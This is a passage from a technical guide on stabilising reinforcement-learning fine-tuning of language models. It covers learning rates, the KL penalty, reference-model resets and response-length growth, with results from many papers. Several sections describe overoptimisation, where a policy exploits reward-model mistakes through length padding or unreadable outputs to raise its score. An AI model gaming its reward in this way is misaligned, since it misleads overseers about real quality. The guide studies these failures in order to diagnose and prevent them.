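The number of updates matters as much as the learning rate. Multiplying it by the average rate gives a rough measure of how far the parameters can move. Huang and colleagues made about 7,800 updates while lowering the rate steadily from 3e-6 to zero, for a total of about 0.012. Hu and colleagues trained on 80,000 prompts. If they used each prompt once, they made about 625 updates, for a total of at most 0.0003. On that assumption, Huang and colleagues' total was nearly 40 times larger, although their starting rate was only six times higher.

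Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can use learning rates around ten times as high as full training can. LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains two small matrices whose product it adds to each large weight matrix. One of the two starts at zero and the other at small random values, so a given learning rate changes the combined weights much less than it would in full training. With 16 columns in the first matrix, a scaling factor of 2 and random values of about 0.01, the first AdamW step changes a typical weight by about 0.08 times the learning rate, compared with about 1 times the learning rate in full training. Copying a LoRA rate into a full training run can therefore easily make that run collapse. The LoRA rate still needs tuning. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) tested 1e-6, 5e-6 and 1e-5 with verifiable rewards and found the rate decisive for stability.

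### Other ways to the same end

**Warm-up** raises the learning rate gradually from near zero at the start of a run. This protects the policy while the optimiser has seen few gradients and the value model still predicts rewards badly, but it does not prevent a later collapse, such as one at step 300. Zheng and colleagues warmed up over the first 10% of steps, but ultimately recommended a different solution to the early problem: training the value model alone until its predictions are good, then starting to update the policy. Hu and colleagues combine the two approaches by freezing the policy at first and using a schedule that warms up and then decays. A run restarted from a checkpoint without the optimiser's saved state should also have a short warm-up, because the optimiser again has no gradient history.

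**A separate learning rate for the value model** lets that model keep up as the policy changes. When the policy's rate has to come down, it therefore makes sense to leave the value model's rate alone at first. There is no agreed ratio. The value model's rate was 3.3 times the policy's in Zheng and colleagues' runs and 18 times in Hu and colleagues', while Huang and colleagues used the same rate for both.

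**Fewer passes over each batch** limit how far the policy can move before it generates fresh responses. They also reduce training on responses from a slightly outdated policy. The drawback is that fresh responses are slow to produce. In Hu and colleagues' 2024 timings for a 7-billion-parameter model, one pass over a batch took 171 seconds, while generating and scoring the responses and the remaining work took 300. Making the same number of updates with one pass per batch instead of four would therefore take almost twice as long. Old data may also do less harm than people expect. When Zheng and colleagues simulated an unlimited store of old responses, they saw only some fluctuation late in training. Runs that already make one update per batch can't reduce the number of passes, and they can still collapse, as Zhang and colleagues' did.

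**Larger batches** reduce the noise itself. In the example above, quadrupling the batch cuts the noise variance from 40 to 10, and a learning rate of 0.1 becomes safe again. With the best rate for each batch size, the bound guarantees nearly the same gain from the same number of responses, 0.045 from one large batch and 0.049 from four small ones. Larger batches therefore mainly suit teams with enough hardware to generate the extra responses in parallel. Other teams can get most of the benefit from a lower rate. Anyone who enlarges the batch for stability should keep the learning rate unchanged, since raising both loses some of the added stability.

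### How far to cut and how long to wait

Halving the rate is a sensible first cut. It reduces the noise penalty by three quarters, and Zhang and colleagues' schedule never cuts the rate by more than half at a time. If a full training run at 1e-5 shows large jumps in several signs, it may be reasonable to go straight to 1e-6, as the Skywork comparison suggests. If cutting the rate to a tenth of its original value doesn't help, the cause is probably something else.

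The run should resume from the last good checkpoint at a lower learning rate, because continuing from the collapsed policy at that rate leaves the damage in place and makes the policy learn more slowly.

How long to wait before judging the lower rate depends on how the original run failed. If the policy was moving steadily in a bad direction, halving the rate means it takes twice as many steps to cover the same distance. If noise was moving it at random, distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it takes four times as many. Run A went from healthy to failing in 40 steps, so the repaired run should stay healthy for at least 80 steps and preferably 160. The 100 steps allowed in that example are enough for a provisional judgement. After a tenfold cut, the wait would be 400 to 4,000 steps, which is another reason to start with a small cut.

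Halving the learning rate often slows training by less than half. When noise is low, it roughly doubles the number of steps needed, each with its own batch of responses, but when noise is high, the slowdown is smaller because much of the larger step was wasted. In the first example, cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the guaranteed gain per update only from 0.045 to 0.036, a loss of one fifth. Cutting the rate late in the run, once the warning signs appear, also preserves the fast early progress.

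The learning rate can also be too low, in which case the logs look calm because the policy is hardly changing. KL barely rises, the clip fraction stays near zero, and the independent judge rates the policy no better than the SFT model. Rounding can make this worse. In BF16, neighbouring numbers around 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so a change of 1e-6 to a weight of that size leaves it unchanged. Training software usually avoids this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights, which is worth confirming before cutting the rate further.

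You can find out whether a cut has only delayed the collapse by plotting the warning signs against the sum of the learning rates so far, instead of the number of steps. If gradient norm, ratio variance and entropy follow the old curves on this scale, the run is heading for the same failure more slowly. If they stay flat well past the point where the old run broke down, the cut has probably worked. Waiting that long matters because the 4-billion-parameter model whose learning rate was first halved at step 250 outlasted the original run and then collapsed anyway.

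Comparing the judge's verdicts at equal KL, as described earlier, shows whether a lower learning rate reduces overoptimisation or only delays it. If it only delays it, the next setting to try is the KL penalty.

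## Raising the KL penalty

Raising β is the natural change to try when the policy has drifted steadily towards responses that the reward model overrates. It has worked much less consistently against sudden collapse.

### The policy that β aims for

For each β, one policy earns the highest reward after the penalty. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, give the standard formula for it:

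π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability of writing response y to prompt x, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula follows from rewriting the objective. For any policy π,

average r − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so no other policy can do better.

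Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference model writes the first response 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the second response 1 point higher.

| β | Best policy's probability of the higher-scoring response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | Nearly 1 |

At β = 0.5, the best policy under the penalty is still slightly more likely to write the response that the reference model favours. At β = 0.05, a one-point reward advantage multiplies the reference model's odds of writing the higher-scoring response by about 485 million. If the reward model gave that point by mistake, the best policy writes the worse response almost every time.

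Only the ratio r/β appears in the formula, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A β that worked with one reward model may therefore be wrong for the next, even with the same data and training recipe. On validation pairs, scores from Huang and colleagues' 2.8-billion-parameter reward model had a standard deviation of 1.4, compared with 1.9 for their 6.9-billion-parameter model.

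The formula also suggests how strongly β affects drift. If the reference model's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the best policy scores s²/β higher on average and has a KL of s²/(2β²). With s = 1, raising β from 0.25 to 0.5 halves the gain from 4 points to 2 but cuts the KL from 8 to 2. At β = 0.05 the predicted KL is 200, far more than most runs reach. With a β that low, the learning rate and the number of steps largely determine how far the policy drifts, and a small increase in β may change little.

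### Estimating the drift and charging for it

Let q be the reference model's probability of a sampled token divided by the policy's. The per-token estimate of KL described earlier is called k1, and k3 is a common alternative:

k1 = −log q

k3 = q − log q − 1

Summing k1 or k3 over the tokens estimates the KL for the whole response, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Suppose there are two possible next tokens. The reference model gives each 50%, while the policy gives them 80% and 20%. If the policy samples the likelier token, k1 is 0.47 and k3 is 0.10. If it samples the other, k1 is −0.92 and k3 is 0.58. Weighted by how often the policy samples each token, both estimates average 0.19, which is the exact KL. k1 varies more between samples and, unlike k3, can be negative.

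An estimate that measures KL correctly can still train the policy wrongly, depending on where the software puts it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that k1 gives the right gradient on average when the software subtracts it from the reward, but an average gradient of zero when the software adds it to the loss. In the loss, the gradient of k1 on a sampled token is the gradient of that token's log-probability. This averages to zero over tokens sampled from the policy, because the probabilities always sum to 1. Such a run has a β in its settings and a KL curve in its logs, but on fresh rollouts the penalty contributes only noise, and raising β would add more.

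In a PPO run, the KL penalty is usually part of the reward. Each token's reward includes its own small penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. The advantage takes later rewards into account, so large penalties later in a response also lower the advantage of the tokens that led to them. If the penalty is in the loss instead, it acts on each token separately. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARMOR* that the penalty is often put in the loss for reasoning tasks to avoid penalising long responses. GRPO uses k3 in the loss. The alternative k2, half the square of log q, gives unbiased gradients there.

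A KL penalty in the reward has a large effect on response length when it is summed over tokens, because the policy can reduce it by writing less. At a drift of 0.05 nats per token and β = 0.05, the penalty is 2.5 reward points for a 1,000-token response and 7.5 points for a 3,000-token one. For a 53-token summary with the same drift per token, it is only 0.13 points, so copying β from a summarisation recipe to a chat model can make the penalty many times larger. If the software averages KL over tokens before applying β, the penalty is 0.0025 points at any of these lengths. A published β can therefore be interpreted only if the report also states whether KL was summed or averaged.

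### When the estimated KL is negative

A true KL divergence can't be negative. A batch average slightly below zero is normal early in a run, when the policy has barely moved and k1 is mostly noise. A strongly negative average means that the rollouts didn't come from the policy whose probabilities the software is using. The average of k1 is then

KL(generator ‖ reference) − KL(generator ‖ policy)

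where the generator is whatever process actually chose the tokens. The result is negative when the rollouts fit the reference model better than they fit the policy.

A minimum response length can cause this by banning the EOS token. Suppose that, at the end of an answer, the policy gives EOS a probability of 90% and the reference model gives it 50%. If the software forbids EOS, the remaining tokens share 10% under the policy and 50% under the reference model. If their relative probabilities are the same in both models, each choice has a k1 of −1.6, although the true KL at that point is +0.4. Thirty such tokens contribute −48 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty becomes a bonus of 2.4 points, which the policy can increase by making the forced tokens even less likely. Raising β enlarges the bonus, and lowering it doesn't correct the sign. The fix is to make the generation settings, including the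 sampling temperature, match those used to compute the probabilities.

This warning doesn't appear in runs that log k3, because the same forced tokens show up as a positive KL of 2.4 each. With either estimate, you can check the KL before the first update, when the policy and the reference model are still identical and it should be almost exactly zero. Huang and colleagues turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it makes token probabilities irreproducible and the KL penalty unreliable.

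### Fixed and adaptive β

A fixed β leaves the final KL to the run. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI did the reverse. They chose a target KL and adjusted β after every batch:

error = clip( (KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

If KL is at least 20% above the target, β rises by 2% per batch. At that rate, β takes about 35 batches to double, which is fast enough when KL climbs slowly but of little use in Run A, the invented example that went from healthy to failing in 40 steps.

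An adaptive β is convenient with a new reward model, whose scores may be on an unfamiliar scale. But β falls whenever KL is below the target, which encourages more drift even if the independent judge already prefers the policy less than before. Adapting β also changes the objective throughout the run, which makes cause and effect harder to separate. A fixed β is therefore better for a diagnostic rerun. For teams that do use an adaptive β, the KL of the checkpoint that the judge rated best is a sensible target.

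### What the penalty can do about overoptimisation

Huang and colleagues' two overoptimised summarisation runs, described earlier, had a KL penalty, but it was too weak. The larger of the two penalties was 4.3 points, roughly 2.6 times the standard deviation of the reward model's scores on validation pairs. At β = 0.2, the penalty for the same drift would have been 17 points, more than the gap of about 14 between the highest and lowest validation scores. Drifting that far would therefore probably not have increased the total reward.

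A higher β might have avoided the unreadable summaries without producing good ones. The 1-billion-parameter reward model behind these runs agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of preference pairs, which is worse than guessing. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter reward models agreed with it on 73% and 77%. Runs with these larger models used the same β of 0.05, and GPT preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. This suggests that a better reward model can make a given β sufficient, but Huang and colleagues didn't repeat the failed runs with a higher β.

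Leo Gao and colleagues did test it in 2022, using the "gold" reward model mentioned earlier as a stand-in for human judgement. They found that the true gain from reinforcement learning followed a simple curve:

gain = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain is 1.5 at a KL of 5, peaks at 1.8 near 20, then falls to 1.5 at 50 and 1.0 at 85. Adding a KL penalty raised the policy's learned score at a given KL but didn't measurably improve its gold score. In these experiments the penalty worked much like stopping early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on the other settings.

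A higher β can hold an overoptimising policy near the peak, which is useful if nobody is monitoring the run to stop it there. Raising the peak probably takes a better reward model. The equal-KL comparison separates the two effects. If the judge rates the policy the same at each KL before and after the change, the higher β has only limited the drift.

The penalty is also meant to protect abilities that the model had before RLHF. Lin and colleagues call the loss of these abilities the "alignment tax". In their main experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model in 2023, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse as reward rose. They tested a KL penalty separately with PPO and found that less forgetting came with less reward, as it had with other restraints. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave a better balance in most of their comparisons. Averaging needs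 no new training run, so it is worth trying before a higher β when the judge rates the policy well but other abilities have suffered.

### Why the evidence on collapse conflicts

The clearest recent case for the penalty comes from *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which used verifiable rewards to train a mixture-of-experts model with 104 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The team compared runs with and without a penalty of β = 0.0001. Without it, the gap between the probabilities computed by the training and generation software grew without limit, entropy collapsed and the reward crashed. With it, none of this happened. The team had chosen an algorithm that strengthens unlikely tokens, which learns faster but is less stable. They removed the penalty in a later stage of their trillion-parameter run, and training stayed stable. That stage began from a freshly distilled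 model and gave each response equal weight regardless of length.

Three other studies from 2026 found that raising the KL penalty didn't solve the problem. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They made one update per batch, so clipping never took effect. GRPO collapsed within 800 steps. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.001, the reward still crashed to zero around step 900.

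Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test in *Stable Asynchrony*, subtracting the penalty from the reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, using rollouts up to 12 updates out of date and hardware chosen because it worsens the mismatch between training and generation. With β = 0.001 the run still collapsed, and its best validation accuracy was lower than without the penalty.

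*ARMOR* covers a much wider range of β and a different failure. The training reward of its 7-billion-parameter mathematics model kept rising while accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, began to fall. The team resumed training with four values of β, using the best checkpoint as both the starting point and the reference model. Values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. At 1.0 the model stayed stable but stopped improving. The pattern was the same with the k2 and k3 KL estimators.

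| Experiment | Failure without the penalty | β | Result with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ring-Zero* | Growing software mismatch, then collapse | 0.0001 | Stable |
| *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary*, GRPO | Collapse with one update per batch | 0.001 | Collapse |
| *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary*, no ratio or clipping | Collapse after 120–180 steps | "Sufficiently strong" | Stable |
| *Stable Asynchrony* | Collapse with out-of-date rollouts | 0.001 | Collapse, lower peak |
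| *ARMOR* | Falling validation accuracy | 0.001 to 0.1 | Delayed decline |
| *ARMOR* | Falling validation accuracy | 1.0 | No further improvement |

Weak KL coefficients (β) explain some of the failures. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy can't gain by drifting more than 1/β nats from the reference model, because the penalty would exceed the largest possible reward. That limit is 1,000 nats at β = 0.001, 10 at 0.1 and 1 at 1.0. GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the exact figures, but a β of 0.001 still does little to restrict drift. The two collapses at that value are therefore weak evidence about stronger penalties, and Zhang, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a higher β might have delayed or prevented theirs.

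The penalty's strength can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest β in the table worked and one a thousand times larger failed. The success at 0.0001 may come from the shape of k3. Its gradient on a token is proportional to 1 − q, which becomes very large in magnitude if the policy makes the token far less likely than the reference model does. At β = 0.0001, the pull towards the reference model matches an advantage of 1 once the token is 10,000 times less likely. A tiny β could therefore stop extreme changes to individual tokens while barely restraining ordinary drift. This is a conjecture, and the *Ring-Zero* comparison doesn't test it.

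The type of reward doesn't explain the disagreement either, since all the runs in the table used automatic checks, but it matters more for deciding which results carry over to RLHF. With an automatic check, moving away from the reference model isn't necessarily harmful, and a model learning to reason may need to move far. Zhang, Kim and colleagues therefore leave the penalty out by default, as does DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used a KL coefficient of only 0.001. A reward model, however, becomes less reliable as responses become less like those it was trained on, so the success of GRPO runs with β = 0 is weak evidence that an RLHF run can do without the penalty.

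The cause of the failure seems to be a better guide. The KL penalty resists accumulated drift, but it doesn't make individual updates less noisy. In *Stable Asynchrony*, a few responses dominated each update just before collapse, and penalising distance from the starting model doesn't spread that weight more evenly. In a related test with a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the learning rate from 1e-6 to 1e-7 reduced the instability, but it also slowed learning and lowered final accuracy.

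Zhang, Kim and colleagues give a similar explanation for their GRPO collapse. They show that a small change to a token's probability alters the whole distribution more when that probability is close to 0 or 1. A change of one percentage point produces about five times as much KL at 95% as at 50%. The penalty limits the average drift, but it doesn't specifically limit these sensitive updates. Their method skips responses to which the policy already assigns a very high probability, and it stayed stable in the same test.

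The failure in *ARMOR* is closer to overoptimisation, and the direction of the KL matters here. KL(policy ‖ reference) penalises the policy for writing what the reference model wouldn't, but penalises it little for dropping what the reference model would write. A policy that abandons 90% of the reference model's responses and keeps the other 10% in their original proportions has a KL of only log 10, or 2.3 nats, which at β = 0.1 is a penalty of 0.23 points. Useful variety can therefore disappear long before the KL is high enough to cause concern. Chat models could lose variety in the same way, which is one more reason to read samples as well as the KL curve.

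None of these 2026 experiments varied β with a reward model. For RLHF, the evidence supports raising β when KL climbs steadily and the judge's assessments worsen. If gradients or probability ratios jump first, it is better to check the learning rate and the software first.

### How far to raise it

The logs contain a useful estimate of how high β needs to be. Extra drift pays as long as each nat earns more than β points, so the relevant quantity is

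(rise in reward-model score) / (rise in KL)

measured from the checkpoint that the judge rated best. Suppose the judge's preference peaked at a KL of 10, with a score of 2.0, and that by a KL of 30 the score had reached 2.6. The harmful stretch earned 0.6 points for 20 nats, or 0.03 points per nat. At β = 0.02 it was profitable. At 0.04 it wouldn't have been, so doubling β is a reasonable first try. In GRPO, the rise in score needs dividing by the typical standard deviation within a group first, because the algorithm rescales rewards in that way.

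This is an estimate from one path through training, and a policy under a higher β may find a way to exploit the reward model at a lower KL. It makes sense to double β once, check the result, and double it again only if KL still passes the level at which the judge's ratings peaked. A very large increase in β can also destabilise a PPO run, because the value model has learned to predict rewards under the old penalty. Going from 0.05 to 0.2 at a KL of 50 immediately lowers the average reward by 7.5 points, and advantages will be unreliable until the value model adjusts. Training the value model alone for a few batches before updating the policy again reduces the problem.

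Doubling β has no effect in a GRPO run where β = 0, but the same ratio gives a starting value. With a nonzero β, the run also needs a reference model, which makes an extra pass over every rollout. Zhang, Kim and colleagues saved about 15% of each step's computation by removing a similar pass, which gives a rough idea of how much computation this one adds.

After the change, the reward-model score will usually be lower than in the old run at the same step, which isn't evidence against the higher β. Reward after the penalty isn't comparable either, since its definition has changed. It is more useful to check whether KL levels off near the intended value, whether the judge's preference holds or improves after the point where it used to fall, and whether responses have become shorter. If KL levels off but the judge's preference still declines, the policy is exploiting reward-model mistakes that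 it can reach without moving far from the reference model. A larger penalty would then suppress good changes along with bad ones, so it makes more sense to examine the preference data.

### Signs that β is too high

A run with too high a β looks much like one with too low a learning rate, but the shape of the KL curve helps to tell them apart. With too low a learning rate, KL is usually still rising slowly when the run ends, whereas with too high a β it rises briefly and then stays flat because the penalty has balanced the reward. If the run is restarted for a short stretch with half the β and KL promptly rises to a new level, β was the constraint.

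When the penalty is part of the reward, too high a β can also make a run noisier. The k1 estimate varies from response to response even if the true KL is constant. If its standard deviation is 10 nats, it adds 0.5 points of noise to the reward at β = 0.05 and 5 points at β = 0.5, which makes a one-point difference in quality hard to detect. Shrinking responses are another sign that β is too high, since ending early is the easiest way to avoid a per-token penalty.

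### When to reset the reference model

Some teams replace the reference model during a run so that the policy can drift further. Tang and colleagues switched to the latest checkpoint every 400 steps to keep the penalty relevant as the model improved. *ARMOR* also used its best checkpoint as the reference when testing β, because penalising distance from the original base model made performance fall quickly.

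The same paper has some evidence on how often to reset the reference model, but it comes from the paper's own method, which uses the reference model to supply correct example responses instead of a KL penalty. On the 7-billion-parameter model, resetting every 80, 120 or 160 steps gave higher accuracy than never resetting. On an 8-billion-parameter model, resetting after every step gave fast early gains, but training later became unstable. Resetting at every step for the first 110 or 180 steps and then keeping the reference fixed avoided the instability.

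Resetting the reference policy needs more caution with a reward model because each reset weakens the KL penalty. If a run reaches its best policy, π_ref · exp(r/β), and that policy becomes the new reference, the best policy for the next round is π_ref · exp(2r/β). Two complete rounds at β = 0.1 therefore end at the same policy as one round at β = 0.05, so frequent resets can undo an increase in β.

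Resetting the reference model makes sense when KL has levelled off, the judge's assessments kept improving until then, and tests of other abilities show no loss. The new reference should be the checkpoint that did best on those tests, which may not be the latest one. After a failure, the original reference should stay. In either case, it is worth continuing to measure KL from the SFT model on a fixed set of prompts to track total drift.

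## Shortening responses

A per-token KL penalty can shorten responses as a side effect, but it doesn't remove the reason they grew. The reward model may give longer responses higher scores, the loss may penalise long bad answers too lightly, or the task may need more text. It makes sense to find the cause before choosing a remedy, because a change that cuts padding in one run can cut useful detail in another.

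### Reward models that favour length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) provide the clearest evidence from RLHF in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on three preference datasets: general questions with human labels (WebGPT), technical questions with labels derived from upvotes (Stack), and conversations with machine-made labels (RLCD). They then sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared reward-model scores before and after training within each band, so that extra length couldn't explain a gain.

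| Dataset | Mean length before PPO | Mean length after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% |

The share is higher on Stack partly because responses there were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that measured nothing but length:

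reward = 1 − |length/target − 1|

A simulated judge preferred the resulting policies to the SFT model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for ordinary PPO. The judge may also have favoured long answers, but that wouldn't fully explain the results. When the researchers picked the longest of eight SFT responses on WebGPT, the judge preferred it only 48% of the time, although it was longer on average than the length-trained policy's responses. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty helped by discouraging repetition, which left more descriptive writing as the easiest way to add length.

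These results describe reward models from 2023, so a newer one needs its own test. One simple test is to score several responses to each prompt and calculate the correlation between score and length. Singhal and colleagues found average correlations of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. Correlations that high are a reason to also test the preference data for length bias.

### How the loss can favour long bad answers

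Work since 2023 has found causes of growth in response length that don't depend on a reward model. One is that GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response before it averages across responses. If a 100-token response and a 1,000-token response are equally bad and both get an advantage of −1, GRPO penalises each token by 0.01 in the shorter one but only 0.001 in the longer one.

When the advantage is positive, the same division gives short responses a stronger push per token. The policy therefore tends towards short good answers and long bad ones, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers some support, reporting that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used correct ones alone.

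Liu, Chen and colleagues' correction, called Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes two divisions. Before clipping, the weights on each token are

GRPO: (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation × response length)

Dr. GRPO: (reward − group average) / constant

The constant divisor can be the length limit. If the limit is 1,000 tokens and a response scores 1 point below its group's average, each token gets a penalty of 0.001, whether the response has 100 tokens or 1,000. The total penalty is now ten times larger for the longer response, and making a bad response longer doesn't reduce the penalty on each token.

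The researchers compared the two methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with verifiable mathematics rewards. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward's growth had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this lengthening and made incorrect answers on the benchmarks much shorter, while maintaining accuracy. The finding should carry over to RLHF, since the argument doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. The same problem may also affect PPO runs. In March 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division by response length in the PPO code of TRL, OpenRLHF and three other open-source projects, although the PPO formula doesn't include it. Anyone using these libraries can check the installed version for it.

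Verma still recommended Dr. GRPO in 2026 as a repair for rambling wrong answers, but it has side effects. Under Dr. GRPO, a 1,000-token response has as much total weight as ten 100-token responses with the same advantage, so a few long responses can dominate an update. The choice of constant also changes the size of the gradient, so gradient norms from before and after the switch are hard to compare. The way the loss is averaged may matter less for final quality, since in Khatri and colleagues' much larger mathematics runs it mainly changed how efficiently the model learned.

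Habits learned on hard prompts can also spread to easy ones. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, tracked mathematics problems that the model solved on every attempt from the start. In GRPO such problems have zero advantages, so they put no direct pressure on length, but responses to them still grew. Words such as "however" and "wait", which often introduce another round of checking, became more common on easy and hard problems alike. The researchers conclude that training on hard problems makes the model check its work more often on easy ones too. A chat model trained to answer difficult questions thoroughly could become wordy on simple ones in the same way, but their experiments didn't cover chat.

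### Why longer responses are harder to train on

Longer responses give the training-inference mismatch more room to accumulate. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1,

gradient error ≤ C · T²

where T is the response length and C = 2BΔ. Here Δ is the largest difference between the two programs' probabilities for the next token, and B is the largest gradient that one token's log-probability can have. One factor of T comes from adding up the errors at each token. The other comes from the text itself: a different choice early on changes everything that follows, so the two programs become more likely to be working from different texts as the response goes on.

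Tripling the length therefore multiplies the bound by nine. A rise from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, at the top of the range in Zhang and colleagues' runs, multiplies it by 16. The bound is an upper limit, and the actual error may grow much more slowly. The bound also suggests that moderate growth in a chat model is less dangerous. Going from 300 to 600 tokens quadruples the bound, but with the same C it is still only 1/25 of the bound at 3,000 tokens.

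Longer responses also reach the length limit more often. Khatri and colleagues found that, with batches of 768 responses, truncation rates of 10–15% typically destabilised training, and performance didn't recover without intervention. However, a run with a limit of about 34,000 tokens stayed stable. Its truncation rate peaked at around 4% and soon fell below 2%. If good answers are reaching the limit, raising it may therefore stabilise a run better than shortening the answers.

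### Lowering the generation limit

Lowering the length limit is the simplest way to shorten responses, and it also reduces the computing time spent on generation. The policy learns to finish sooner if responses cut off at the limit earn little or no reward, but how to score them is a separate decision.

Tighter length limits make training noisier. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) generated 16 responses to each of 512 mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and gave zero reward to any response that exceeded the limit. The average variance of the advantages rose from 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens to 0.30 with 12,000, 0.32 with 8,000 and 0.40 with 4,000. Early in training with the 4,000-token limit, all 16 responses received zero reward on about half of the problems, so those problems provided no training signal.

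GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes this worse. If only one of 16 responses finishes in time and earns 1, the group's average is 0.06 and its standard deviation is 0.24, so the successful response gets an advantage of 3.9. In a group with eight successes, each gets an advantage of only 1. A single response that happened to finish just before the limit can therefore have a large influence.

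*DLER* instead divides by the standard deviation across the whole batch. If that deviation is 0.4, the lone success gets 2.3 and each of the eight successes gets 1.25, so the ratio falls from 3.9 to 1.9. In the experiment, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling with ordinary GRPO. With batch-wise normalisation, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3% higher at a similar length.

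Batch-wise normalisation is probably most useful when the length limit cuts off many responses. Khatri and colleagues found that it performed similarly to group-wise normalisation and to no division.

The full *DLER* recipe also loosens the upper clipping limit and replaces prompts on which every response earns the same reward. The paper reports 69% fewer tokens and no loss of accuracy on AIME 2024 (55.6%, compared with 55.4% for the original model). Wu and colleagues retested the published model and measured 50.6%, compared with 55.1% for the original. Both teams used the same temperature and almost the same generation limit, so the difference is hard to explain. It would be safer to expect a limit this tight to reduce accuracy somewhat on hard problems.

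### Penalising length gradually

A graded penalty reduces the reward as a response approaches the limit, so there is no sudden drop from full reward to zero. Khatri and colleagues tested this version, which comes from DAPO:

penalty = clip( (L_max − length)/L_cache − 1, −1, 0 )

L_max is the length at which the penalty reaches its full size, and L_cache is the number of tokens over which it builds up. With L_max = 14,000 and L_cache = 2,000, the penalty is 0 at 12,000 tokens, −0.5 at 13,000 and −1 at 14,000. Khatri and colleagues gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers −1, and applied the penalty only to correct ones. A correct answer of length L_max therefore earned 0, still more than a wrong answer.

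In RLHF, the length penalty should be scaled to the spread of the reward model's scores. A deduction of 1 point is large if scores typically vary by 0.5 points, but mild if they vary by 5. The penalty should apply only to responses longer than nearly all of those the independent judge rates well, so that it mainly affects outliers.

Group-wise normalisation can undo this scaling. Suppose that four responses are all correct and only the longest receives a penalty, of −0.1. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the longest response has an advantage of −1.7, the same as if its penalty had been −1. *EFRame* (2025) warns that in groups where every answer is right or every answer is wrong, a length term can dominate the advantage and even reward wrong answers for being short. Near-identical scores from a reward model cause the same problem. Without the division by the group's standard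 deviation, a small penalty has only a small effect on the advantage.

Rewarding responses for being shorter than others in their group is riskier, because the target length keeps falling as the policy gets more concise. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) saw training accuracy fall at first under such a scheme while total reward rose, as the model learned to write answers that were too short. They preferred to give correct answers a bonus for staying under a target length and to set the actual limit much higher, so it rarely truncated responses. With targets adapted to each problem's difficulty, their 1.5-billion-parameter model used 63% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 and gained 6.1 percentage points in accuracy.

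### Forcing the reasoning to end

Some models write a long section of reasoning before their final answer. The software can interrupt this reasoning with a message that time is up, and the model then writes its answer. Unlike a plain cut-off, this leaves a complete answer to score. Khatri and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens so that the model would learn to cope with different lengths.

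Replacing the interruptions with the graded penalty didn't improve performance after 16,000 GPU-hours. The difference in final accuracy was within the margin of error, so accuracy alone gives no strong reason to prefer either method. Interruptions work better with models that follow instructions well, and they have no obvious use in a chat model that answers directly. The policy doesn't generate the inserted sentence, so the software should exclude it from the loss and the KL estimate.

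### What worked with a reward model

The experiments with limits and interruptions all used verifiable rewards, but Singhal and colleagues tested several remedies in RLHF. The table gives the mean response length under each remedy and, in brackets, how often the simulated judge preferred its responses to those from standard PPO. A dash means the reward failed to rise during training.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
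|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard PPO) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Rescaling the rewards | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72 (44%) |
| Tripling β from 0.04 to 0.12 | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Leaving out long responses | 127 (48%) | – | – |

No remedy worked well on all three datasets. The length penalty applied to responses of every length, which may be one reason it so often stopped the reward from rising. Even where responses became much shorter, the remaining reward gains still came largely from length, because the reward model hadn't changed.

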